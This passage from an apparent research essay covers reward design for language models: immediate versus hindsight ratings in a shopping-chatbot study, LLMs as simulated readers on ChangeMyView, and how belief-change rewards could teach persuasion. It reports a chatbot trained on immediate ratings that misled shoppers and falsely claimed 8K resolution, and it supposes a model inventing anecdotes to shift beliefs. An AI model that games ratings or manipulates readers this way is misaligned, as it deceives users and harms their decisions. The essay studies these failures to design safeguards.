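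A chatbot can improve its immediate ratings by making the shopper too optimistic. This works less well with hindsight ratings, because the simulated outcome depends on the product rather than on what the chatbot said about it.

The researchers tested the trained chatbots on 200 people. Shoppers chose between products whose features they could learn only from the chatbot. They rated the chatbot, found out whether their purchase met their needs, and then rated the chatbot again. The utility measure in the table is −1 for a purchase that doesn't meet the shopper's needs, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable purchase, depending on its price.

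| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Immediate ratings are a poor guide, as the first row shows. Shoppers initially rated the two chatbots about equally good, although one led them to much worse decisions.

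For vitamin C, a simulated reader could decide whether to buy tablets, live through a winter with the usual number of colds, and then rate the answer. This would penalize an answer that immediately persuaded the reader to buy them. It would not show whether the reader later forgot a caveat, because the simulated purchase comes right after the conversation. The human participants also did everything in one session.

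A developer could have the simulated reader forget some caveats before deciding. But the developer would first need to know how quickly people forget a caveat in each position, which the delayed experiment is meant to measure. Without that data, the training would only reproduce the developer's assumptions about forgetting.

### Simulated readers

A language model could also stand in for readers and estimate what they would believe. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested this idea using Reddit's ChangeMyView forum, where people post an opinion and mark replies that change their minds. Eight models played the original poster and judged replies from 3,016 pairs, each containing one marked and one unmarked reply. The models judged each reply separately.

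The models were wrong in 41% to 46% of their judgments, while random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. Their agreement with the posters, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.079 and 0.178, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. People may also find it hard to predict which reply changed a stranger's mind, but a reward built on such predictions would still be mostly noise.

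The errors also followed patterns that could distort training. Replies that introduced new content and used assertive language persuaded people more often, but the models favored replies that stayed close to the original post. The models also gave too much weight to credentials and too little to emotional appeals. A model trained on their judgments might learn to repeat the user's words and cite authorities. Using several models as judges might not solve this, because they agreed with one another more than with people.

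The results also depended on the prompt. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite played the poster, it wrongly predicted a change of mind in 37.6% of its judgments. As an outside observer, it did so in only 8.6% but missed many more real changes.

Band and colleagues had much more success with simulated readers because their task was easier. A reader who sees "I estimate with 75% confidence" mainly has to extract the number. Predicting whether a believer in vitamin C will accept the trial results is harder, and closer to what Chen and colleagues tested, though they didn't test order or delay. Predicting what that person will remember next week is harder still.

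Simulated readers could still help a developer find answers in which a caveat is unclear or seems to apply to the wrong claim. Before using them to predict what readers believe a week later, the developer should compare their predictions with an experiment that measures people's beliefs after that delay, using answers the simulation has not seen.

### Would this reward teach models to persuade?

Rewarding a model for changing beliefs could teach it to manipulate people, even if the target belief is accurate. Suppose there are no limits on what the model can write about vitamin C. An invented story about a woman who took it daily and still caught six colds in one winter might lower readers' belief to 0.10, for a loss of 0.0025. If an honest account of the trials left them at 0.20, the loss would be 0.0225, so the model would get a higher reward for the invented story.

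A developer can prevent this by having people check the claims and evidence first, then letting the model change only their order. The model could not then invent a story or leave out the exception for marathon runners. Scoring readers' beliefs about several claims from the same answer would also discourage an order that corrects one belief by making readers doubt everything else.

Even with this restriction, order can influence people for bad reasons. In the homeopathy experiments, order may have had some of its effect because people were reluctant to contradict themselves. But an answer has to have some order, and the one that leaves readers with the most accurate beliefs is easier to defend than the one they like best. Training on approval can also teach a model to mislead. The chatbot that Liang and colleagues trained on immediate ratings falsely told shoppers that televisions had 8K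 resolution.

The larger risk lies in who chooses the target probability. A supplement company could set it at 0.60 instead of 0.05, and the same training would teach the model the order that best preserves a false belief. Developers should therefore take targets from independent reviews of the evidence and publish those targets. They should leave out of training questions of values, which have no correct probability, and questions on which the evidence is too inconsistent to support a number.

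Letting the model change only the order also limits what the training can achieve. A caveat that includes a specific trial result may influence readers for longer than a vague one, wherever it appears, but a model that can't change the wording can't make a caveat more specific. Letting the model choose among several caveats that people have already checked would be safer than letting it write its own.
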